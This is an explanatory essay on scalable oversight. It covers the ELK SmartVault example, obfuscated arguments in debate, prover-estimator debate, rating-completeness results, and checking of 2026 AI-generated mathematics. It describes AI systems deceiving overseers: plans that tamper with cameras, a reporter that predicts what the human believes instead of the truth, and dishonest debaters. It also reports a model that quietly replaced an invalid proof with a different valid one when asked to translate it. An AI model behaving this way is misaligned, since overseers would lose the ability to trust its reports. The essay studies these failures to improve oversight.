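Cotra argued for premise 3 in an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, where she considered what happens once models outperform the experts who mark the answers. Suppose the same kinds of tools let novices match experts in several fields and work for people at several levels of ability, and that no expert knowledge leaked into the tools. She wrote that there is then no particular reason to expect the tools to fail when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. She was very unsure about this stage and claimed only that the tools had a good chance of continuing to work.

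The argument is attractive because the tools do not obviously depend on anyone knowing more than the person who uses them. For example, an assistant might help homeowners judge wiring as well as apprentices do, apprentices as well as electricians, and electricians as well as inspectors. It might help inspectors too if it works by breaking a hard question into easier ones, but not if it works because inspectors secretly supplied the answers, which is why the rule against leaks matters so much here.

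Once a model surpasses the best humans, nobody can supply an answer key. Each further improvement takes the developer one more step away from the last test result. If a method had an independent 98 per cent chance of continuing to work at each step, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five steps but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50. Cotra's argument supports the first few steps. It gives little support to the much stronger claim, which she did not make, that the method would work on a model far beyond any human.

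She also suggested checks for the early steps. One was to use hindsight, for example by comparing a share-picking model that assisted experts had trained with one trained on how prices later moved. But she added in a note that outcomes would eventually become too hard to judge, because a much more capable system could compromise the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them. Nine months later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) built an imaginary case around that possibility.

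### The diamond and the camera

In this case, a woman keeps her diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop even sophisticated thieves. She can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does that for her. The AI works in three stages.

1. A predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
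2. People rate predicted footage, and developers train a model to predict those ratings.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage should earn a high rating.

People only have to judge the predicted footage, not follow the actions, which may be far too complicated. But some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Their predicted footage looks perfect, so the system may choose one of them. More cameras would make both harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

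A predictor that correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show must in some sense contain the information that somebody doctored it. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. To extract it, developers could attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal workings and train the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

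The developers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the machinery, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is obvious. People would label each case, and the reporter would learn to give the same answers. The developers would then use it on plans that nobody understands.

Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether a person would call it "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
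- The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Situation | Truth | Person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes it | No | No | No | No |
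| A thief takes it while the camera shows flawless fake footage | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People can check only the first three situations, in which both reporters are always right. Every measure that compares assisted people with unaided people, with the model or with experts therefore gives the same result for both reporters. The reporters differ only in the last row, where the person's own answer is wrong. A developer who used that answer as ground truth would penalize the honest reporter.

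Training could even favour the human simulator. If people mislabel a single training case, the simulator reproduces their mistake, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the right answer.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

A developer might look for harder cases with trustworthy labels. Suppose one person operates the machinery, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the case. The operator might think of three of the camera's hundred software vulnerabilities and exploit one of them, number 9. The observer checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and the operator's label shows the error.

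Sandwiching experiments do something similar by having experts mark answers that novices can't judge. But a reporter that imitated a more careful person, one who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, would pass this test and still miss an attack that exploits physics no human knows. Better labels rule out simulators of less informed people, but not of the best-informed people available.

Christiano and colleagues also considered giving people AI assistance, through debate or similar methods, and assumed for the sake of argument that it worked perfectly. It could still fall short, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it. They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might need far more computation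 to train. A predictor could therefore have knowledge that its overseers couldn't gain from any feasible amount of assisted study.

In a more speculative proposal, people would adopt whatever picture of the world best predicted the footage. That picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case they could not use it to answer the owner's question.

Because the reporters could not be told apart by their answers, Christiano and colleagues looked at how each one produces them. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation. Penalising long computations might therefore favour the translator. People could also compare answers across nearly identical cases. A reporter would look suspicious if it mentioned tampering when a fake screen had a visible tear but not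 when the screen was intact.

The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) describes how a bad reporter might pass each of these tests, but treats penalising computation as an idea worth pursuing. A follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same diamond example and tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to stay there.

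### Arguments with one hidden mistake

In the vault, the predictor has the relevant information and the difficulty is extracting it. Debate is meant to extract it by giving an opponent a reason to expose falsehoods, but this works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, and Christiano tested this in trials where people played both the debaters and the judge. Their 2020 report *Debate update* describes problems they found and the rule changes they made to fix them. For instance, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and settle on its meaning only after hearing the objection, so the new rules allowed cross-examination.

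After these changes, a dishonest debater arguing about a physics problem could still often give a long argument for a wrong answer, with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is called an obfuscated argument. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the debater may not know where the error is either.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but no ordinary computer can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and states that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows there must be a false one, but neither he nor Alice can tell which it is. If he challenges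 a statement at random, he almost certainly picks a true one.

Here Bob can also win by showing the judge the quick test. On a question about physics or economic policy, he may have nothing comparable and can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If the judge accepts the complaint, honest debaters with long arguments lose, but rejecting it lets dishonest ones win.

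Spot checks help only when a false conclusion would require many false steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 of them at random. If a single false step can make the conclusion false, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 false steps to make the conclusion false, she has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They thought the problem might be an important limitation both for debate and for schemes that divide a question among many helpers, such as Christiano's chain of Hughs.

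Tests on questions with known answers could easily miss this failure. The arguments on such questions are often short enough for a competent debater to find the error, so a judge could do very well on these tests. On a harder question, she might check every step that the debaters dispute, find nothing wrong and accept a false conclusion.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, researchers proposed a new form of debate in which Bob no longer has to locate the error. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true. Alice then picks a step and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They debate that step in the same way, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

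Suppose Alice's argument has 100 essential steps, one of which is false. Bob gives each step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37 per cent, so her conclusion is in doubt. To defend it, she has to find steps for which 99 per cent is clearly too low. But neither of them knows which steps are safe, and this now weakens her case instead of his.

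Without a further condition, Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 100 steps are true, he can still give each one a probability of 99 per cent, and Alice would have to show that the right figure is 100, which is very hard when the difference is only one percentage point. The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not greatly change the conclusion. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses.

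This restriction is serious because some true answers may be supported only by a long chain of reasoning in which every link is essential, and such an argument is not stable. A conclusion supported by three independent meter readings is stable, because lowering the probability of each reading by one point barely affects the conclusion. The guarantee also assumes that the judge gets the smallest claims right, and it concerns the strategies available to the debaters, which training might not find.

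Within these limits, though, the result supports premise 3 in a way that test scores cannot. It would give a developer a reason to trust debate on a question whose answers nobody can mark, provided they had grounds to think the question had a stable argument.

### When understood cases settle the rest

Lang and Forré give conditions under which a person's ratings of work she understands determine the value of work she doesn't understand. They assume that she cares about a fixed set of features, and that her score for a piece of work is the sum of the values she places on those features, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. Even if her beliefs are wrong, a developer who knows what they were can still learn from the score by treating it as a rating of the work she thought she was seeing.

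A simplified version of one of their examples has a rater who scores three computer programs.

| Program | Features she believes it has | Features it really has | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works, has a security hole | 3 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 |
| C | Works, has a security hole | Works, has a security hole | −2 |

The developer learns from A and B that she values a working program at 3 points and simplicity at 1. If these were the only programs, the developer couldn't tell from her scores what she thinks of security holes, and could wrongly infer that she likes them and train a model to add more. But she noticed the hole in program C and took off 5 points. The developer can therefore work out that she would have given program A −2 instead of 3 if she had understood it, even though she never discovers her mistake.

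Lang and Forré call such a set of ratings complete when it leaves no ambiguity about the value of any possible piece of work. This is guaranteed if, for every piece of work x, suitable numbers z exist such that

λ(x) = Σ z(o) ε(o)

where the sum runs over all the rated items o. Here λ(x) lists the features that x really has, and ε(o) lists the features that the rater believes o has. Applying the same numbers to her scores gives the score that x deserves by her own values.

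A new program, D, works, is simple and has a security hole that she could never spot. Its features are those she saw in B, plus those she saw in C, minus those she saw in A, so its value is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1. Nobody has to ask her about D, and her answer would have been wrong because she would have missed the hole. Knowledge about the rater can also make up for missing ratings. If the developer knew that she disliked security holes five times as much as she liked simplicity, her rating of C would be unnecessary.

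When the condition holds, success on understood cases carries over to the rest. But to do the calculation, the developer must know that the rater missed the hole in A and, more importantly, that D has a hole, so the calculation is impossible if nobody can find the hole in D.

Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply both kinds of information. They also prove that the developer's list of features need not match the rater's own, as long as it can express everything hers can and leaves no ambiguity. That makes the proposal more practical, but the developer still has to trust a model's account of what is in D. The owner of the diamond has the same problem. Everybody knows that she wants the diamond in the vault, but she still has to find out whether it is there.

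### How much weight a worst case deserves

A sceptic could object that an imaginary vault does not show how often real training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues would largely agree. They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But they reject a proposal if it fails in any conceivable case, however unlikely. They focused on the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

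In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem, which has the same limitation. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. They first prove that, under suitable conditions, honest answers from a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are true. This suggests developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

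Suppose an evaluator marks every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other circumstances. If training does not favour one agent over another when they perform equally well, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to identify correct code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would think of the code.

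They prove a stronger result for an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. An ideally capable agent is then certain to imitate the evaluator, because that earns the most reward.

The result about a perfect evaluator assumes that training favours none of the solutions that score equally well, but real networks learn some solutions more easily than others. Cotra made a similar point in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She thought it might be impossible to find a method that works under the worst assumptions about how models generalise, but possible to find one that works given how they actually learn.

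OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments offer her some support, because many students surpassed their weak labeller, which they could not have done by simulating it perfectly. But human labellers may be easier to simulate.

So the sceptic is right that the vault gives no estimate of how likely the failure is. But the tests don't give one either. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that training produced a direct translator, and suppose that the only alternative is a human simulator. Both pass every test that people can mark, so after a perfect score the probability of a direct translator is

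(p × 1) / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

Someone who was 70 per cent confident before the tests should still be 70 per cent confident after ten thousand correct answers. The tests can rule out an incompetent reporter, but evidence for choosing between these two has to come from elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues recommend experiments on models that researchers have given hidden knowledge. Because the researchers know what is hidden, they can check whether a method reveals it.

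The harm a human simulator would do depends on how far the AI has surpassed the best humans. If the AI is only slightly better than they are, very few plans would fool a careful person, so the two reporters would nearly always agree. Cotra's modest claim could then hold even if training had produced the human simulator. But the SmartVault searches for plans that earn a good report rather than picking plans at random.

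Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 90 would keep the diamond safe and 10 would lose it but fool a person. If the reporter is a human simulator, all 100 get a good report, and one in ten of them is bad. If the thieves become so skilled that only five plans would keep the diamond safe, two thirds of the plans with a good report are bad, although still only one plan in a thousand would fool a person.

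## AI mathematics in 2026 and the substitutes for expert checking

In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems, and mathematicians could not readily tell which were right. Seven weeks later, more than half of the main results still had no machine-checked proof. Yet mathematics looks like the easiest subject in which to test people who oversee an AI system that outperforms experts, because a proof is either valid or it isn't, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language.

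This is a problem for premise 2, that developers can rank two overseers using ground truth on a test set. If experts can't supply the ground truth, developers need a substitute, and several proposed substitutes measure something other than accuracy.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, written largely by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The claims listed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical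 computer science, and a solution to an algebra problem open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when the article appeared.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

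Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the 722, but this figure includes only problems that somebody had found, some of them minor, so it is not an error rate. The withdrawals also show that errors can spread through a family, so the 722 manuscripts amount to far fewer than 722 independent tests of the model.

By 29 November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the unchecked majority. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model succeeds, or how often it produces a convincing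 proof of something false.

Many experts could not reach a verdict. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". But an unintelligible proof may still be correct. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, which called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. It may have found a real error, or it may have failed to follow the work of a stronger model.

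Press reports sometimes gave the impression that experts had already confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted had confirmed them. But the group stressed that its participation did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

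OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and Inc. Russia describe a different checking arrangement for each, and the table lists these alongside the earlier claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI released | Checking by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations can break down (Navier–Stokes) | Written proof and machine-checked proof | The institute that offers the prize calls the problem apparently solved, pending review |
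| 372 families of results | 722 manuscripts | Machine-checked proofs for about 42 per cent of main results |
| Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension | Written proof | Anyone can study it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Written proof and machine-checked proof | Three specialists lead the review, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | No proof | Five physicists hold the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced before releasing it |

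Experts can struggle to judge a proof even when they already know the answer. First Proof, a challenge from earlier in 2026, consisted of ten research problems that its authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, OpenAI's chief scientist said that at least six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being right. The Sociable reported that mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six.

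### What a machine-checked proof establishes

OpenAI used Lean, a programming language that rejects a proof unless each step follows from definitions, axioms or results already proved. A writer can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or assume it as an extra axiom, so a reader has to check for both. If a proof passes without either, the formal statement is a theorem, which is much better evidence than an expert's opinion that the argument looks sound.

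People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a proof that she will never sell more than she has in stock. If somebody writes this as "stock minus sales is never negative" using natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof for any shop, even one that sells five kettles when it has three. Spotting the mistake takes someone who knows how Lean subtracts and what the shopkeeper wanted.

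The written proof may also be wrong even when the formal statement is exactly right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a deliberately wrong proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). It then treats both factors as non-negative, although the first is −1 at x = 0.

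When asked to translate an invalid written proof into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have approved an invalid argument.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same problem arose with OpenAI's most famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean proof that a flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) the same day.

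Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes about 10,000 AI agents that reached a solution after 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking. OpenAI says the result proves statements C and D of the institute's formulation. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and proving either would settle the prize problem. The exact statement still matters, because someone who wanted to know about a fluid with no outside force would need a different theorem.

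Bastounis and his co-authors compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match. One lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function, which measure how fast it changes, using up to four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code does not show it to be right.

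Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the mismatch is harmless for someone who wants only the answer. It matters much more to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's fluid-flow argument, which Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer program can solve in every case. But the result is about a method that would work for all possible texts, and a specialist can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in the lemma in less than four minutes when asked to look for it, and the researchers could check its answer against the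 paper and the code.

### Lean as an answer key

Formal proof could supply the ground truth for comparing assisted and unaided mathematicians. Researchers would give both groups mathematical statements that nobody yet knew to be true or false, ask how likely each was to be true, and score the answers as formal proofs appeared. The difference in scores would measure the improvement over unaided judgement, and no expert would have to outperform the model.

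Lean confirms true statements more readily than it exposes false ones. A failed attempt to formalise a proof may mean that the theorem is false, that the proof has a repairable gap or that nobody has spent enough time on it. If researchers tested judges only on results with a finished Lean proof, the correct answer would always be "true", and a judge who approved everything would score 100 per cent. They would also need false statements, and Lean can show that a statement is false only if somebody proves its negation.

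Requiring formal solutions tests whether an AI system can formalise mathematics as well as whether it can solve the problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems for which a system must submit its solution in a formal language. By default, each system may spend $300 per problem. Epoch warns that formalising a major result is essentially a separate project, so a system could find a correct proof and still fail.

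It also matters who translates the problems into formal statements. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for a set of results published in August 2026, the company helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. That makes the company accountable, but an outsider would still want to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

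### Errors in expert answer keys

Answer keys written by experts can also be wrong. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the entire set, even though mathematicians had written the problems specifically to test AI.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found an even higher rate, but it covered only problems that OpenAI's models had often failed to solve. In this benchmark, AI systems try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests mark the results. The audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark, before counting any faults in the problems outside the audit.

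Random errors in an answer key make a real improvement look smaller. If the key is wrong on a share e of yes-no questions and its errors have nothing to do with the judges' errors, then

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × (T − H)

With an error rate of 20 per cent, an assisted judge who is really right 90 per cent of the time would score 74 per cent, and an unaided judge who is really right 70 per cent of the time would score 62 per cent. The measured gain would be 12 points, although the true gain is 20.

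Shared errors are worse because they can reverse the ranking. With the same key, a perfect judge would score 80 per cent, while one who had learned to reproduce all the key's mistakes would score 100. A developer who kept the higher-scoring method would select for those mistakes.

### Cotra's three substitutes

Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* sketched alternatives to expert marking, including a comparison of assisted novices with assisted experts. If a tool brings out everything a model knows, its users' prior knowledge should matter much less. A homeowner and a licensed inspector would then reach the same verdict on the same wiring, even if the inspector could not have reached it alone.

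This comparison measures agreement. If the two groups disagree on 80 of 1,000 yes-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one group has made 40 or more mistakes. But if both groups accept every answer the model gives, they will agree on all 1,000 questions even if the model is wrong on 100. The comparison can therefore expose a poor method without an answer key, but agreement does not show that people judge better with the method than without it.

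Hindsight, which Cotra suggested for share-picking models, is a better substitute where outcomes become known. People can record forecasts with and without help, and researchers can score both sets after the events. The scores can show whether people forecast more accurately with help than without it. This works only if people can reliably observe the outcomes and the forecasts don't change them.

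It is also slow and needs many events. Suppose unaided people are right on 60 per cent of yes-no forecasts and assisted people on 65 per cent. If two groups answered separate questions, each would need about 750 results for the five-point gain to be twice its standard error. That is feasible for next month's share prices or election results, but not for the effects of a new city plan over the next 40 years. A developer could use the short-term questions to choose a method for the long-term ones, but this would rely on premise 3 again.

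Cotra's other substitute is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears when the SmartVault's AI predicts tampering that the camera will not show. In principle, this pattern could distinguish two reporters that give identical answers on every case people can check. This approach assumes that the researchers have identified the pattern correctly and that the model has no other way to represent the same fact.

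A model's own explanation of its reasoning is no replacement for expert checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that such an explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer and may leave out factors that biased it.

When researchers use a tool to look inside a model and find no sign of deception, they have shown only that they detected no error. To test whether the tool improves on unaided judgement, they could use models with planted knowledge, as Friedl and colleagues recommend, and see whether people discover more of it with the tool than without it. This test would cover only the kinds of secrets that researchers know how to plant.

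### Checking answers against one another

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed another approach, which is to look for answers that cannot all be right. This can expose errors even if nobody knows the right answer. They found a chess program that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a crime to his record.

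Suppose an AI gives a 60 per cent chance that a bridge will need repairs next year and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. The two must add up to 100, so at least one is off by 10 points or more, and the city engineer can see this without knowing anything about the bridge. But an AI would pass this consistency check if it answered 50 per cent to both questions for every bridge in the country, or if it lied consistently.

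Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues later tried to connect consistency with accuracy. Their paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measured inconsistency by how much a trader could profit from a forecaster's contradictory probabilities. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Inconsistency can therefore give an early warning of inaccurate forecasts, before the outcomes are known, but this is a correlation among particular forecasters. A developer who trained a model to avoid contradictions could make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

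To apply the comparative standard, a developer could test whether people contradict themselves less often with an assistant than without one. Fewer contradictions would mean that people were more consistent, but to claim that their judgement had also improved, the developer would need evidence that consistency and good judgement are correlated for those people using that assistant.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

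*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from the answers that experts can rule out, even when no single expert can identify the right one. For example, a cardiologist may not know enough to diagnose an illness that involves several branches of medicine, but might still be able to say that it is not a heart condition.

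Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, they have the right answer. Otherwise they know only one answer that is wrong, and they record whether the AI avoided it. If q is the share of these rejected answers that the AI avoided, the estimate of its accuracy is

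A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In 400 diagnoses with four options each, the chosen specialist will on average confirm an answer in 100 cases and reject an answer in the other 300. If the AI avoided the rejected answer in 270 of those 300 cases, q is 0.9 and the AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent.

The formula works because the specialist rejects one of the three wrong answers at random. The AI therefore chooses the rejected answer only when it is wrong, and then only a third of the time on average. It chose the rejected answer in 10 per cent of cases, so its true error rate should be about 30 per cent.

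Because most mistakes stay hidden, the estimate is less precise than an ordinary score. With 300 rejections, its standard error is 5.2 points. A full answer key for the same number of questions would reduce that to 2.6. Yin and colleagues calculate how many rejections give the same precision as n full answers:

number of rejections = (1 + (K − 2) / A) × n

At an accuracy of 70 per cent, matching the precision of 300 full answers takes about 1,157 rejections. The researchers can do better by also using the confirmed answers. In this example, the best combination of the 100 confirmations and 300 rejections has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

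The formula works only if the hospital chooses the specialist at random. If it instead asked doctors to reject whichever option looked most absurd, even a mediocre AI would nearly always have avoided that option, so q would be close to 1 and the formula would give an accuracy close to 100 per cent. Specialists' mistakes also affect the estimate. Each percentage point of error in q changes it by three points, or by nine if there are ten options.

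The method also requires more knowledge than it may seem to. Each specialist must be able to confirm or reject one answer reliably, so a hospital could learn the right diagnosis by asking all four about the same patient, even though no single doctor could diagnose every case. The method reduces the number of people who must look at each case, but it doesn't help with questions that are beyond all of them.

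Unlike a consistency check, this method estimates accuracy. Researchers could apply the formula separately to the answers of assisted and unaided people, then subtract the unaided estimate from the assisted one to get T − H. They would need a lot of questions, because two separate estimates with standard errors of about five points each can't reliably detect a gain of ten points. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks and also used it to choose between designs for AI agents.

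### Accepting a claim after many small checks

An average score is not much help to a person who has to decide about one particular claim. Zhang and his co-authors apply an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The AI makes a claim, and the person repeatedly chooses some part of it to check. Each check the claim passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

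The guarantee requires somebody to estimate, for each kind of check, the maximum probability that a false claim passes however the AI answers, and the maximum probability that the person carries out the check incorrectly. Given these two numbers, Zhang and colleagues prove a maximum chance of ever accepting a false claim, and a minimum chance of accepting a true one if the AI responds adequately to each question.

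Their own example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must satisfy 200 requirements about speakers and rooms, and a bad one might break only one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random then has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. To bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent, she would need 598 random checks if the same requirement could be picked more than once, whereas checking each requirement once would find any conflict in 200.

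The approach works much better when one small check can reveal an error anywhere in the claim. Freivalds' check does this for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The reviewer multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than multiplying them by each other. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and passes all of five checks at most about 3 per cent of the time.

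A reviewer's mistakes can lead her to accept wrong products and reject correct ones. Suppose she carries out each check incorrectly up to 5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, a wrong product then passes each check 55 per cent of the time, and she needs six checks to keep false acceptances below 5 per cent. But a correct product must also pass all six, and its chance of doing so could be as low as 74 per cent. To be sure of accepting at least 90 per cent of correct products with six checks, she would have to keep her error rate below about 1.7 per cent per check.

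If both bounds are sound, the result is stronger than an average improvement, because it limits the risk for every false claim and every strategy the AI might use. It can also meet the comparative standard. If unaided reviewers accept 30 per cent of wrong products, a procedure that accepts at most 5 per cent catches more errors. To show that the procedure is better overall, researchers would also have to compare how often each approach accepts correct products.

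The bound on human mistakes is the harder of the two to establish. It has to be measured by having people check material whose correctness the researchers already know, and those people might be more tired or easier to confuse in real use. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this bound, because their simulations used language models as reviewers. On two sets of difficult questions, answers the AI reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

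OpenAI's manuscripts would be a good place to apply the idea. For a result with a Lean proof, the chance that a false formal statement passes is close to zero. Researchers would still need to measure a bound on how often a mathematician reading that statement would wrongly conclude that it matches the claim in the manuscript.
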